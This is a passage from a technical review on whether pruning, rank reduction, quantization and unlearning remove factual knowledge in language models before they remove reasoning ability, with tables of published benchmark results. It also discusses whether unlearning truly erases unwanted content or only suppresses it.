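Finally, researchers could briefly retrain the edited model on half of the sums and test it on the other half. This is a version of Goodfire's suggestion to train useful skills back in. If accuracy recovered only on the practiced sums, the model probably stored each sum separately. If it recovered just as quickly on the unpracticed sums, the model must have a method that applies to both halves.

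## What pruning and rank reduction remove first

Engineers have long removed weights from neural networks so that they need less compute to run. These methods don't target memorized text, so they offer an independent test of whether a model loses knowledge before reasoning ability as it shrinks. Early results on language models suggested that it does. Results from models trained to reason at length are mixed, partly because researchers measure knowledge and reasoning in different ways.

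### How one-shot pruning chooses weights

One-shot pruning sets a chosen share of a trained model's weights to zero, without retraining afterward. This share is called the sparsity. The two standard methods for language models, SparseGPT and Wanda, descend from *Optimal Brain Damage*, which LeCun, Denker and Solla published in 1989. Their method applies the damage formula mentioned earlier, half the curvature times the squared value, to each weight individually.

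SparseGPT and Wanda avoid calculating the curvature of the whole model's loss by treating each layer separately. As Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, both methods run a small sample of text through the model and try to keep each layer's output close to the original:

$$\min_{\hat W}\ \lVert (W-\hat W)X\rVert^2$$

W is the original matrix, Ŵ is the pruned one, and X contains the layer's inputs for the sample, known as the calibration text. For this error, the curvature of the weight in row i and column j is 2‖X<sub>j</sub>‖², where ‖X<sub>j</sub>‖ is the overall size of input j across the text. The 1989 formula then estimates the damage as

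$$\tfrac12\cdot 2\lVert X_j\rVert^2\cdot w_{ij}^2=\bigl(|w_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j\rVert\bigr)^2$$

Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the size of its input, and deletes the lowest-scoring weights first. A weight of 2 on an input of size 1 scores 2, while a weight of 0.5 on an input of size 10 scores 5, so Wanda deletes the larger weight first. SparseGPT also considers how inputs vary together, and it adjusts the weights that remain. If two inputs are always equal and each has a weight of 1, SparseGPT can delete one weight and raise the other to 2 without changing the output.

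A weight that is used only for one rare fact will usually multiply an input close to zero, so it tends to score low. Like the curvature edit, pruning therefore discards what the sample text rarely uses. However, it deletes single weights instead of directions, and it may keep a large weight that the curvature edit would remove.

### Fact recall fell before learning from the prompt

Jin and colleagues gave the first clear evidence that pruning damages some abilities much sooner than others. They tested six models with up to 33 billion weights on tasks that relied less and less on stored facts. The table shows how far SparseGPT could prune four of these models before their average accuracy fell by more than 5 percent of its original value:

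| Task | What the model has to do | Highest sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book questions | Recall a fact from the weights | 30–40% |
| Open-book questions | Find the answer in a supplied text | 50–60% |
| Overriding questions | Give the supplied text's answer when it contradicts the real fact | 70% |
| Learning a function | Infer a rule from 32 examples and apply it to a new case | 60–70% |

A model can answer the open-book questions by ignoring the text and recalling the answer, which doesn't work on the overriding questions. Pruning even improved one model's accuracy on those overriding questions by 9.7 percent, perhaps because its stored facts interfered less with its use of the text.

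In the last task, each example has four whole numbers between −10 and 10 and a label. A linear classifier, a small neural network or a decision tree generates the labels, so knowledge of the world doesn't help. Jin and colleagues also made the linear version harder by using longer lists of numbers, until the original models could barely learn it. The pruned models still did about as well as the originals.

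None of these tasks requires multistep reasoning. A model can copy an answer by finding the right place in a text. To fit a classifier, it has to infer a rule, but it then outputs a single label without building on its own intermediate results. A 5 percent loss on each step would also compound, so the model would solve only about 60 percent as many ten-step problems.

Separately trained smaller models showed the same pattern. Within the OPT family, going from 30 billion to 13 billion weights reduced closed-book accuracy by more than 5 percent, while going down to 6.7 billion reduced open-book accuracy by no more than 5 percent. Jin and colleagues suggest that storing more facts takes more space, while a small set of weights can handle many kinds of learning from a prompt.

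If this explanation is right, the order of loss doesn't show that facts and skills occupy different weights. A skill could share matrices with thousands of facts and still survive longer because it needs less space. A test on LLaMA-13B provides more direct evidence. Pruning 60 percent of the MLP weights reduced fact recall by 14 percent more than pruning 60 percent of the attention weights, while the two kinds of layer mattered about equally for the linear classifier. But the model has about twice as many MLP weights as attention weights, so the comparison partly reflects the number of weights removed.

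### Rank reduction that improved fact recall

Rank reduction can also improve a model's answers. *The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) introduced layer-selective rank reduction (LASER), which removes the components with the smallest singular values from one weight matrix, without retraining. In GPT-J, the best results came from MLP matrices in later layers, where LASER could often remove well over 90 percent of the components without harm. The best single change raised accuracy on CounterFact from 13.3 to 24.1 percent.

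CounterFact tests factual knowledge, such as the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux, although the paper's subtitle describes this result as improving reasoning. Most of the facts that GPT-J got right only after the edit were rare in its training data. The curvature edit on OLMo-2, by contrast, damaged rare facts most. The two results come from different models and different edits. The closest comparison would be closed-book scores after singular-value truncation, which Merullo and colleagues did not report.

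The gains also depend on a separate search for each task. Sharma and colleagues used a fifth of each dataset to choose the matrix, the layer and the number of components to keep, then measured accuracy on the rest. They did not produce a single edited model that did better on every task. On HotPotQA, whose questions require combining facts, GPT-J's accuracy went from 19.6 to 19.5 percent after the edit.

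Llama 2's score on a logic task called Epistemic Reasoning rose from 44.8 to 63.4 percent, but the edit may have changed which answer it gave by default without improving its logic. The task has only two possible answers, and the other two models, RoBERTa and GPT-J, both scored exactly 37.1 percent before the edit, which would happen if both always gave the same answer. Always giving the other answer would score 62.9 percent, close to Llama 2's score after the edit.

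To find out what the removed components did, Sharma and colleagues ran GPT-J with only those small components in the edited matrix. On questions whose answers LASER had corrected, the model produced either common words such as "the" and "of" or wrong answers of the right type. They suggest that these components compete with the correct answer, so removing them lets the model output a fact it had already stored.

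### Why the removed components favor generic words

In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) studied how this competition develops. They trained a small two-layer transformer on sequences of characters in which one character served as a trigger. Half the time, the trigger preceded a target character that differed between sequences, and otherwise it preceded a generic token that was the same in every sequence. The model had to predict what came after a trigger at the end of the sequence.

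The trained model gave the generic token a probability of about one half, as in the training data. After the researchers removed the second MLP layer, the model predicted the target with about 98 percent probability. The MLP had learned the fixed link from trigger to generic token, while the attention layer had learned to find the target earlier in the sequence.

Chen and colleagues explain this division with a theorem about a simpler network at the start of training. The MLP sees the trigger directly, and the generic token follows it in every sequence, so the gradients from different examples add up. Attention averages over the whole sequence, which dilutes this signal. After one step, the preference for the generic token is proportional to

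$$\alpha\ \text{ in the MLP}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\alpha}{N}\ \text{ in attention}$$

where α is the share of generic tokens after the trigger and N is the number of ordinary characters. With the experiment's values of 0.5 and 65, the signal is 0.5 in the MLP and about 0.008 in attention. Once the MLP has learned the generic token, attention receives a stronger signal from the target.

Pythia-1B behaved similarly. Given "Madrid is located in", the full model assigned a probability of 49.9 percent to "the" and 7.9 percent to "Spain". After LASER, "the" fell to 2.7 percent and "Spain" rose to 30.0 percent. The model had learned to predict "the" within about ten training steps, long before it learned the fact.

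However, "the" is a good continuation of that prompt. The full model went on to write that Madrid is located in the north of Spain, and when the prompt ended with "in the country of", it predicted "Spain" without any edit. Part of LASER's gain on CounterFact may therefore come from scoring only the next token. Chen and colleagues count fact recall as reasoning because the model must combine a subject with a relation, so their distinction between association and reasoning differs from the distinction between knowledge and reasoning.

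They also tested LASER on GSM8K, varying the number of solved examples in the prompt:

| Model | One example | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0% → 66.1% | 82.7% → 82.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7% → 46.1% | 56.0% → 53.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.6% → 73.6% | 79.7% → 77.0% |

Truncation helped when the prompt gave little guidance but lowered the score on the standard test, which includes eight solved examples in the prompt. Those examples may already suppress the generic continuations that LASER removes. If so, truncation makes an existing ability easier to use when the prompt gives little guidance, but slightly damages it when the prompt includes solved examples.

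### Models trained to reason at length

Newer models can write thousands of tokens of intermediate steps, so researchers can test pruning on problems much harder than Jin's. Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, applied SparseGPT to two models trained on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1. They tested them on competition mathematics (AIME), logic puzzles (FOLIO) and closed-book questions that require combining several facts (MuSiQue):

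| Model | Sparsity | AIME 2024 | FOLIO | MuSiQue, exact answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion weights | 0% | 63.3% | 78.8% | 13.0% |
| | 40% | 56.7% | 73.9% | 6.0% |
| | 50% | 26.7% | 70.9% | 6.0% |
| | 60% | 0.0% | 65.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen, 32 billion weights | 0% | 66.7% | 82.3% | 1.0% |
| | 40% | 53.3% | 78.3% | 2.0% |
| | 50% | 30.0% | 75.4% | 3.0% |
| | 60% | 0.0% | 65.0% | 0.0% |

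Zhang and colleagues conclude that pruning harms knowledge more than reasoning. The Llama model's results support this at 40 percent sparsity, where it had lost half of its MuSiQue score but only a tenth of its AIME score. But at 50 percent, it had lost slightly more of its AIME score than of its MuSiQue score. The Qwen model answered almost no MuSiQue questions even before pruning, so its results are weak evidence either way. These are single runs, and one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. The results show more clearly that simpler logic survives much more pruning than competition mathematics does.

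In *UniComp*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) reached the opposite conclusion. After SparseGPT removed half of Llama-3.1-8B's weights, the model's MMLU score fell from 61.4 to 48.3 percent and its GSM8K score from 76.8 to 36.9 percent. The model kept 79 percent of its knowledge score but only 48 percent of its mathematics score.

Part of this gap comes from the format of the tests. MMLU has four options per question, so guessing scores 25 percent. The model kept 64 percent of its margin above guessing on MMLU, still more than it kept on GSM8K. Qwen-2.5-7B pruned with Wanda kept 90 percent of that margin, close to the 87 percent of its score it kept on GSM8K, but it kept only 56 percent of its score on MATH-500, a harder set of mathematics problems.

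Multiple-choice questions are also easier because the model only has to recognize the answer. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on the same questions with and without answer choices, in several languages. Among questions it had answered correctly in both formats before pruning, the pruned model could still pick the answer but no longer produce it for 12 percent of the English questions and 39 percent of the Swahili ones. The first token of the missing answer typically still ranked third or fourth among the model's predictions. With ten randomly sampled outputs per question, at least one was correct for 56.3 percent of questions, compared with 57.0 percent before pruning.

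Pruning can therefore suppress an answer without erasing it. The questions came from reading comprehension datasets, so the result may apply more to producing answers in general than to recalling facts without a source.

A fairer comparison requires the model to write its own answer on both kinds of test. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports such scores for Qwen3-8B-Base, using a method that prunes gradually while retraining the model and ranks weights with a curvature estimate based on the Fisher information. At 70 percent sparsity, accuracy fell from 25.9 to 14.4 percent on open factual questions and from 87.6 to 28.1 percent on GSM8K, a mathematics test. The model therefore kept 56 percent of its factual score but only 32 percent of its mathematics score.

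Even this comparison depends on what counts as one unit of each ability. If a typical GSM8K problem takes three steps, as in the earlier estimate for the curvature edit, keeping 32 percent of the score means keeping about 68 percent of the accuracy on each step. By this measure, the model lost less accuracy per reasoning step than per fact. Its errors also differed from the calculation mistakes common after the curvature edit. In one problem about overtime pay, the pruned model calculated the hourly overtime rate correctly but did not multiply it by the number of hours.

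*A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* (2026) pruned a quarter of the structure from small networks built to solve mazes. The pruned networks still got 86.4 percent of individual cells right, down from 99.5 percent, but the share of mazes they solved completely fell from 86.8 percent to zero.

### Reasoning that does not stop

A pruned model can also fail because it never gives a final answer. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, pruned six reasoning models and tested them on mathematics and code, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer. These are the scores for a Qwen model with 14 billion weights:

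| Test | Original | 50% sparsity | 60% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, harder problems | 88.4% | 82.4% | 67.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 54.2% | 35.8% | 26.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 73.2% | 62.4% | 37.6% |

On MATH-500 problems that the original models could solve, raising a 7-billion-weight model's sparsity from 50 to 60 percent increased the share of unfinished answers from 3.8 to 16.8 percent, while the share of finished but wrong answers rose only from 4.5 to 5.4 percent. About 41 percent of the unfinished answers at 60 percent sparsity contained the correct result, usually near the beginning, but the model then repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

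Allowing four times as many tokens barely improved accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues had more success by adding a vector to the models' internal signals that steered them toward finishing rather than repeating. But for the 14-billion-weight model at 60 percent sparsity, this raised average accuracy across the three tests only from 44.0 to 47.1 percent. The average before pruning was 71.9 percent, so the change recovered about a ninth of the loss.

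The low rate of wrong answers may also overstate how well reasoning survived, because the problems a pruned model finishes may be the easier ones. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that at higher sparsity some ability is truly gone and only retraining can restore it. They tested no factual questions, so their results don't show whether knowledge would have disappeared before reasoning did.

### Calibration can change the order

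SparseGPT and Wanda try to keep the weights that matter most on their calibration text, so the choice of text could determine which ability fails first. The default is ordinary web text. Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* that reasoning models do most of their computation on text they write themselves. When they added the model's own reasoning to the calibration text, the model performed much better after pruning.

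Von Rad and colleagues found a similar effect when they calibrated SparseGPT on mathematics and science questions. The pruned Llama-3.1-8B then scored 55 percent on GSM8K instead of 36.9 percent, and it maintained its performance on knowledge tests. Deleting the same number of weights can therefore harm mathematical performance by very different amounts, depending on the calibration data. Some of the gain may be specific to GSM8K, since the calibration set included problems from it.

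*Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) illustrates this risk. Developers had often retrained pruned models on GSM8K. These models then did reasonably well on GSM8K but frequently answered other questions with nonsense. Reasoning-based calibration also has limits on hard problems. In *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long--Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026), a model pruned with a variant of Lucas's method lost 1.9 points on GSM8K but 14.0 on AIME. It also used about twice as many tokens as the original model on GSM8K problems.

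Researchers can reverse Jin's order by choosing which weights to remove. In *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (2026), removing the weights most closely linked to mathematics sharply reduced mathematics scores, while scores on MMLU and a reading test stayed fairly stable. This is better evidence for some separation than the order of loss under general pruning, because it shows that a targeted edit can damage one ability much more than others. But both comparison tests were multiple-choice, so they may have missed some of the damage.

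### Fewer bits instead of fewer weights

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, typically 4 or 8 instead of 16, and deletes none of them. Zhang and colleagues recommend it for tasks that need a lot of knowledge, because they think knowledge depends more on the number of weights than reasoning does. Their results only partly support this. Storing the 70-billion-weight Llama model in 4 bits using GPTQ left its AIME score intact and lowered its MuSiQue score from 13.3 to 10.3 percent. At 3 bits, the model still had every weight but lost most of its measured knowledge, with MuSiQue falling to 4.7 percent, below the 6.7 percent that remained after SparseGPT deleted half of the weights. Its AIME score fell from 65.6 to 46.7 percent.

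Von Rad and colleagues again found the reverse order. Compressing Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits with AWQ left its MMLU score almost unchanged but lowered its MATH-500 score from 30.2 to 22.0 percent. The survey *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise reports that 8-bit storage is nearly harmless but 4-bit storage can damage performance on complex tasks. The test format may explain much of this disagreement, because Zhang's factual test required written answers and von Rad's was multiple-choice.

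As Jin and colleagues found, pruned models lose stored facts before they lose the ability to use a text or learn a simple rule from examples. This order does not generally extend to multistep reasoning. The ability to write long mathematical solutions and programs often fails as early as fact recall, or earlier.

### What would settle the order

A better test would compare single facts with single reasoning steps. Researchers could write problems about invented people and places, put all the necessary information in the prompt, and vary the number of steps from one to ten. The rate at which a pruned model's accuracy falls with each added step would indicate how much of its per-step accuracy it had kept. Researchers could compare that with its accuracy on written answers to questions that each require one stored fact, grouped by how often the fact appears in the training data. Before pruning,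 the model's accuracy would need to be similar on both sets and not close to zero or 100 percent.

The researchers would also have to examine the written solutions. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends separating arithmetic errors from logical ones and checking whether the model cut its solution short or left out steps. Sampling several answers to each factual question would show whether the model had lost a fact or only failed to give it in its first answer.

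Finally, the researchers should prune the same model using several calibration texts, some rich in facts and others in reasoning, and compare the results with random deletions that raise perplexity by the same amount. If facts disappeared first every time, the order of loss would be a property of the model. If the order changed with the calibration text, it would mainly reflect what that text led the pruning method to keep.

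## Whether unlearning can delete knowledge and spare reasoning

Unlearning targets content that researchers choose, whereas pruning and rank reduction discard whatever seems least necessary in a model. Researchers train a finished model further, using a forget set of unwanted text and usually a retain set of text that the model should still handle well. Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had never seen the forget set. In practice, it may stop producing the unwanted content but still have it in its weights, or it may lose abilities that researchers didn't mean to remove.

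### How researchers train a model to forget

The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the ordinary training step on the forget set:

new weight = old weight + learning rate × gradient

Researchers usually combine this with ordinary training on the retain set, so the procedure as a whole minimizes

(loss on the retain set) − (loss on the forget set)

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point because the loss on the forget set has no upper limit. The gradient on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is that token's probability. This gradient shrinks in ordinary training as the model improves, but gradient ascent lowers p, so 1 − p grows from 0.01 when p is 99 percent to 0.99 when p is 1 percent. The gradient is therefore largest on text the model has already forgotten.

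Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. They used TOFU, which has 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. Under gradient ascent, the model's general performance quickly dropped to zero and its answers turned into gibberish. Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), replaces the forget-set term with

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p}{p_0}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

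where p is now the probability of the whole unwanted answer, p₀ is its probability before unlearning and β is a setting. The gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by

$$w=\frac{2p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta}+p_0^{\beta}}$$

With β equal to 1, this factor falls from 1 at the start to 0.18 when the answer has become a tenth as likely and 0.02 when it has become a hundredth as likely, so the push weakens as the model forgets. When the task was to forget 10 percent of the authors, NPO with a retain set was the only method tested that both passed a statistical comparison with a retrained model and largely preserved general performance.

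Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal signals instead of its answers. It comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which also provides 4,157 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. RMU picks a layer and minimizes

$$\underbrace{\lVert h(x)-c\,u\rVert^2}_{\text{text to forget}}+\gamma\,\underbrace{\lVert h(x)-h_0(x)\rVert^2}_{\text{text to keep}}$$

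Here h(x) is the layer's signal for the text x, h₀(x) is that signal before unlearning, u is a fixed random vector, and c and γ are settings. The first term scrambles the signal for unwanted text, and the second keeps the signal for other text unchanged.

None of these formulas depends on where the model stores the unwanted content, so training can satisfy them by blocking access to it without removing it.

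### What unlearning does to reasoning models

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, tested RMU on two models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They also tried a repair, R²MU, which makes two changes. It scrambles the signals for the model's own reasoning about hazardous topics, and it keeps the signals for worked solutions to mathematics problems close to the original. The table shows accuracy on hazardous questions (WMDP), on two mathematics tests and one set of difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond), and on MMLU:

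| Model | Method | WMDP | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | Original | 61.8% | 33.3% | 86.0% | 38.9% | 53.0% |
| | RMU | 30.7% | 26.0% | 86.4% | 36.0% | 46.0% |
| | R²MU without the mathematics text | 32.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 45.6% |
| | R²MU | 30.9% | 33.3% | 84.2% | 40.4% | 46.4% |
| 14 billion weights | Original | 75.7% | 53.3% | 93.8% | 50.0% | 73.4% |
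| | RMU | 30.6% | 33.3% | 72.9% | 40.5% | 68.2% |
| | R²MU without the mathematics text | 31.0% | 6.7% | 26.2% | 17.7% | 68.2% |
| | R²MU | 30.7% | 50.0% | 91.0% | 48.0% | 68.4% |

RMU reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions almost to the 25 percent expected from guessing. It also lowered scores on the three reasoning tests, by an average of about 3 points for the smaller model and about 17 for the larger one. NPO did far more damage, reducing the larger model's scores to zero on all three.

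GPQA Diamond is multiple-choice, so guessing would score about 25 percent. To score zero, the model must have stopped giving usable answers. The same probably happened to the smaller model under R²MU without the mathematics text, since its MMLU score was almost the same as after RMU. In both cases, the zeros may reflect an inability to write long, coherent text more than a loss of every reasoning skill.

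The full repair recovered 84 percent of the larger model's average loss on the reasoning tests and nearly all of the smaller model's. Some of this recovery is unsurprising, because the repair used mathematics text and two of the three tests are mathematical. The recovery on the third test, GPQA Diamond, is better evidence that the repair helps in other subjects. The repair did little for MMLU scores, which stayed 5 to 7 points below their original level. Part of that loss may be intended, since MMLU includes questions on virology and computer security.

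RMU also left unwanted knowledge in the models' written reasoning. Wang and colleagues had another model check the reasoning for facts or hints related to the hazardous question. It found them in 20 percent of cases for the smaller model and 31 percent for the larger one after RMU, but in 1 percent or less after R²MU.

However, the check counted irrelevant text as a success, so a model that wrote nonsense would pass. *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) applied R²MU to questions about invented authors and found that reasoning broke down on 95 to 100 percent of the questions about forgotten authors. In the paper's example, the model repeats fragments of text and never reaches an answer. R²MU may therefore preserve reasoning in mathematics but destroy it on the forgotten subject. A model that had lost only its facts should still reason about an author whose biography was in the prompt.

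Maccoby and Wang's own method avoids this collapse but does not change the weights, so the knowledge is still in the model. When a small classifier detects a sentence that reveals information the model was meant to forget, the system discards the rest of the reasoning and inserts a learned vector that steers the model toward an "I don't know" answer. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found the same trade-off in models that also process images. Existing methods either left information in the reasoning or severely damaged the reasoning, and their solution also steers the model while it runs.

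### Forgetting an algorithm and trying to reinvent it

If unlearning removes a fact and leaves reasoning intact, the model might be able to work the fact out again. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tested this with 20 well-known algorithms, such as Dijkstra's shortest-path method. For each algorithm separately, they trained three models with 4 to 12 billion weights to stop discussing it. They then gave the models a programming problem that required a solution as efficient as that algorithm, and let them run code and revise their attempts.

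Two of the models could solve almost all the problems before unlearning. Afterward, none of the three ever solved the problems for nine of the algorithms without a hint. The table shows the average success rate across all 20:

| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

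The gains from step-by-step hints suggest that unlearning left much of the models' programming ability intact. Gemma never reinvented Strassen's fast matrix multiplication method, but it succeeded in 88.3 percent of attempts once the prompt explained the steps. This difference resembles the gap in performance between closed-book and open-book questions after the curvature edit. But following a description is easier than inventing a method, so the results don't show whether unlearning also damaged the reasoning needed for invention. The original models may have succeeded by remembering the algorithm, without ever being good at inventing it.

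The failures also don't prove that the algorithms were gone. The training rewarded readable answers that revealed nothing about the target algorithm, and a model can do this by avoiding the subject. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues left the weights unchanged and stopped the models from writing words in an algorithm's name. Success rates still fell by 19 to 39 percent, so blocking a cue can make a model fail at something it has stored.

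### Aiming at the right weights

Unlearning can erase content from a model's weights or only suppress it, so that the model stops expressing content its weights still hold. Researchers can better distinguish the two if they know which weights to inspect. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) identifies vectors in two models' weights that encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their use, while directly disabling the vectors removed the associated knowledge.

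That approach depends on identifying the vectors correctly. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided the problem by choosing the storage place before the model saw the data. They took OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights and continued their training on ordinary text mixed with documents about 1,200 invented people. The procedure was as follows:

1. Divide the people into six groups, and assign each group its own random 5 percent of the eligible weights.
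2. When the model trains on text about a person, change only the weights assigned to that person's group. When it trains on ordinary text, change all the weights.
3. Keep the people whose details the model has learned, such as an email address, birth city, phone number or driver's license number.
4. Ask an unlearning method to remove details from three of the groups and preserve details from the other three.
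5. Compare the weights that the method changed with the weights assigned to the three groups it was meant to forget.

To measure precision, Boglioni and colleagues score each weight by, for example, how far it moved or whether it moved back toward its earlier value. They calculate the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the right place has a higher score than one from elsewhere. This probability is 0.5 for a method that changes weights indiscriminately and 1 for one that targets the right weights perfectly. They tried several ways of scoring and reported the result most favorable to the method.

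They tested SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, and two methods that first try to locate the relevant parts of the network, AlphaEdit and MemFlex. For comparison, they applied gradient ascent with a retain set only to the correct weights. They call this version OracleGrad, because it uses information that would not be available for an ordinary model. These are the results for email addresses in the 7-billion-weight model:

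| Method | Precision | Tokens of unwanted answers still predicted | Average probability of answers to keep | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 37.1% | 1.5% | +0.2 points |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 1.6% | 0.0% | −1.5 points |
| SimNPO | 0.512 | 9.8% | 100.0% | −28.8 points |
| OracleGrad | 0.911 | 1.6% | 99.9% | −1.5 points |

In both models and for all four kinds of personal data, the existing methods selected which weights to change little or no better than chance. SimNPO's precision was at most 0.516. OracleGrad's precision is high by design, because it can change only the correct weights. The more informative result is that such a simple method made the model forget the email addresses while keeping the other answers and doing little damage to general knowledge. SimNPO lowered the larger model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, depending on the kind of data, but lowered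 the smaller model's score by less than 3.

MemFlex suppressed the unwanted addresses just as well as OracleGrad without targeting the right weights. After MemFlex, the model still ranked every token of the answers it should have kept as the most likely, but with much less confidence, so the probability of those answers fell close to zero. A method can therefore pass a test of forgetting even if its changes are not specific to the stored content.

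Deleted content often returns after further training, so a model's failure to produce it is not enough to show that it is gone. When Boglioni and colleagues trained the edited models on other people's details, the model edited with OracleGrad leaked the fewest deleted email addresses. SimNPO did as well as OracleGrad on phone numbers and driver's license numbers, even though its edits were poorly targeted.

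### Whether the right place matters

An earlier experiment seems to contradict the LACUNA results. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, also stored data in known weights, but found no benefit from targeting those weights during unlearning. They used two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, and the invented authors from TOFU. They trained each model on the authors it would keep, changing all the weights. They then taught it the authors it would forget, changing only a random 10 percent of its value vectors, each of which is what one MLP neuron adds to the model's internal signal when active.

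They then applied each of four unlearning methods, including NPO and RMU, once to the correct value vectors and once to an equally large random set elsewhere. They measured the balance between forgetting and retention in two ways. None of the 16 comparisons showed a reliable difference, with p-values between 0.31 and 0.72. For NPO on the Llama model, one measure of this balance was 0.619 for the correct vectors and 0.625 for the random ones.

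Suppose a stored fact adds 3 to a signal. An edit can reduce that contribution to zero, or it can make another neuron subtract 3. Both edits give the same output, but the second leaves the stored fact in place, and later training that disturbed the other neuron could expose it. Similarly, when Lee and colleagues trained the MLP layers to produce the same outputs as in a model that had never learned about the unwanted authors, changing the wrong value vectors worked about as well as changing the right ones.

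The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, for several reasons:

- **What they compare.** Lee's group changed only the location and kept the method the same. Boglioni's group compared OracleGrad with methods that also had different objectives, and did not report OracleGrad's objective applied to an equally large set of wrong weights. LACUNA's results therefore cannot establish how much of OracleGrad's success came from its aim.
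- **What else the weights store.** In LACUNA, the details to keep and the details to forget were in separate sets of weights, so staying within the right set protected the other details. In Lee's experiment, the first round of training had changed every weight, so the value vectors that stored the unwanted authors could also have held information about the others.
- **How they measure success.** Lee's group looked mainly at what the model could still output. Boglioni's group also tried to recover the forgotten data through further training, which is where suppression and erasure should differ most.

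The experiments suggest that an edit can stop a model from producing stored content without changing the weights that store it, but that erasing the content may require changing those weights. The evidence for the second claim is weaker because it rests mainly on one comparison between OracleGrad and methods that differ from it in more than what they target.

Both experiments also stored information artificially. Ordinary training adjusts all the weights for every text, and Boglioni and colleagues accept that memories in ordinary models may not be very localized. For sensitive data, they suggest confining memorization to particular weights during training, as in the methods described earlier.

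### Entanglement as a cause of damage

Even perfectly targeted unlearning would damage content the model should keep if that content shared its internal structure with the unwanted content. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested whether such entanglement makes unlearning do more of this damage. They trained six models, each with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia. The models had the same design and training text, but SGTM, the method that reserves some weights for biology, was applied for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of training.

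More SGTM made the models' internal signals for biology articles more distinct from those for other articles, by three measures. The largest change came between 40 and 60 percent SGTM. Wybitul and colleagues then tried to make every model forget biology, without using the reserved weights or giving the unlearning methods any information about them.

They compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which makes the correct token about a third less likely. The cost was the rise in loss on unrelated subjects:

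| Unlearning method | How it works | Cost in the most entangled model, relative to the least entangled |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | Raises the loss on biology, concentrating on tokens the model predicts confidently | About 4 times |
| RMU | Scrambles internal signals for biology | About 4 times |
| Weight divergence | Trains on other subjects while pushing all weights away from their old values | About 1.3 times |

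The difference for weight divergence is uncertain because the error ranges overlap. RMU did about a hundredth as much damage as weight divergence in every model, so a fourfold difference under RMU is small in absolute terms. The model with 20 percent SGTM did about as well under RMU as the least entangled models. The result for weighted gradient ascent is the clearest, and it also held for medicine, chemistry and earth science, which are close to biology and which the researchers had left out of the retain set.

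This is the most direct evidence so far that entanglement causes some of the damage from unlearning, because the text and the unlearning methods stayed the same. But SGTM changes more than entanglement, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge. It also concentrates biology in particular weights and, as Shilov's group found, can keep a model from learning biology well. If the least entangled models had also learned less biology, an equal rise in loss may not mean that unlearning removed an equal amount of knowledge. Each level of SGTM also had only one trained model, so chance differences between training runs could have contributed.

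The experiment separates biology from other subjects, not recall from reasoning. A model could have low entanglement between biology and history and still use the same weights to recall a fact and to draw a conclusion from it.

Entanglement may also affect individual facts, depending on the unlearning method. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, scored questions about Harry Potter and US senators by how closely the people and things they mention are connected in the source texts. Before unlearning, four models answered questions with higher scores more accurately, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. Training the models to give generic replies weakened the correlations to 0.16 to 0.33. Gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other answers made them negative, at −0.14 to −0.25.

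Shah and colleagues interpret the first result as suppression and the second as damage to shared structure, since gradient ascent would repeatedly alter the weights behind well-connected facts. When they rewrote questions to name more closely connected people and things, accuracy also moved in opposite directions under the two methods. However, their score measures connections in books and articles, not in the weights, and a question that names more people may also contain more clues.

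### A test that would separate facts from reasoning

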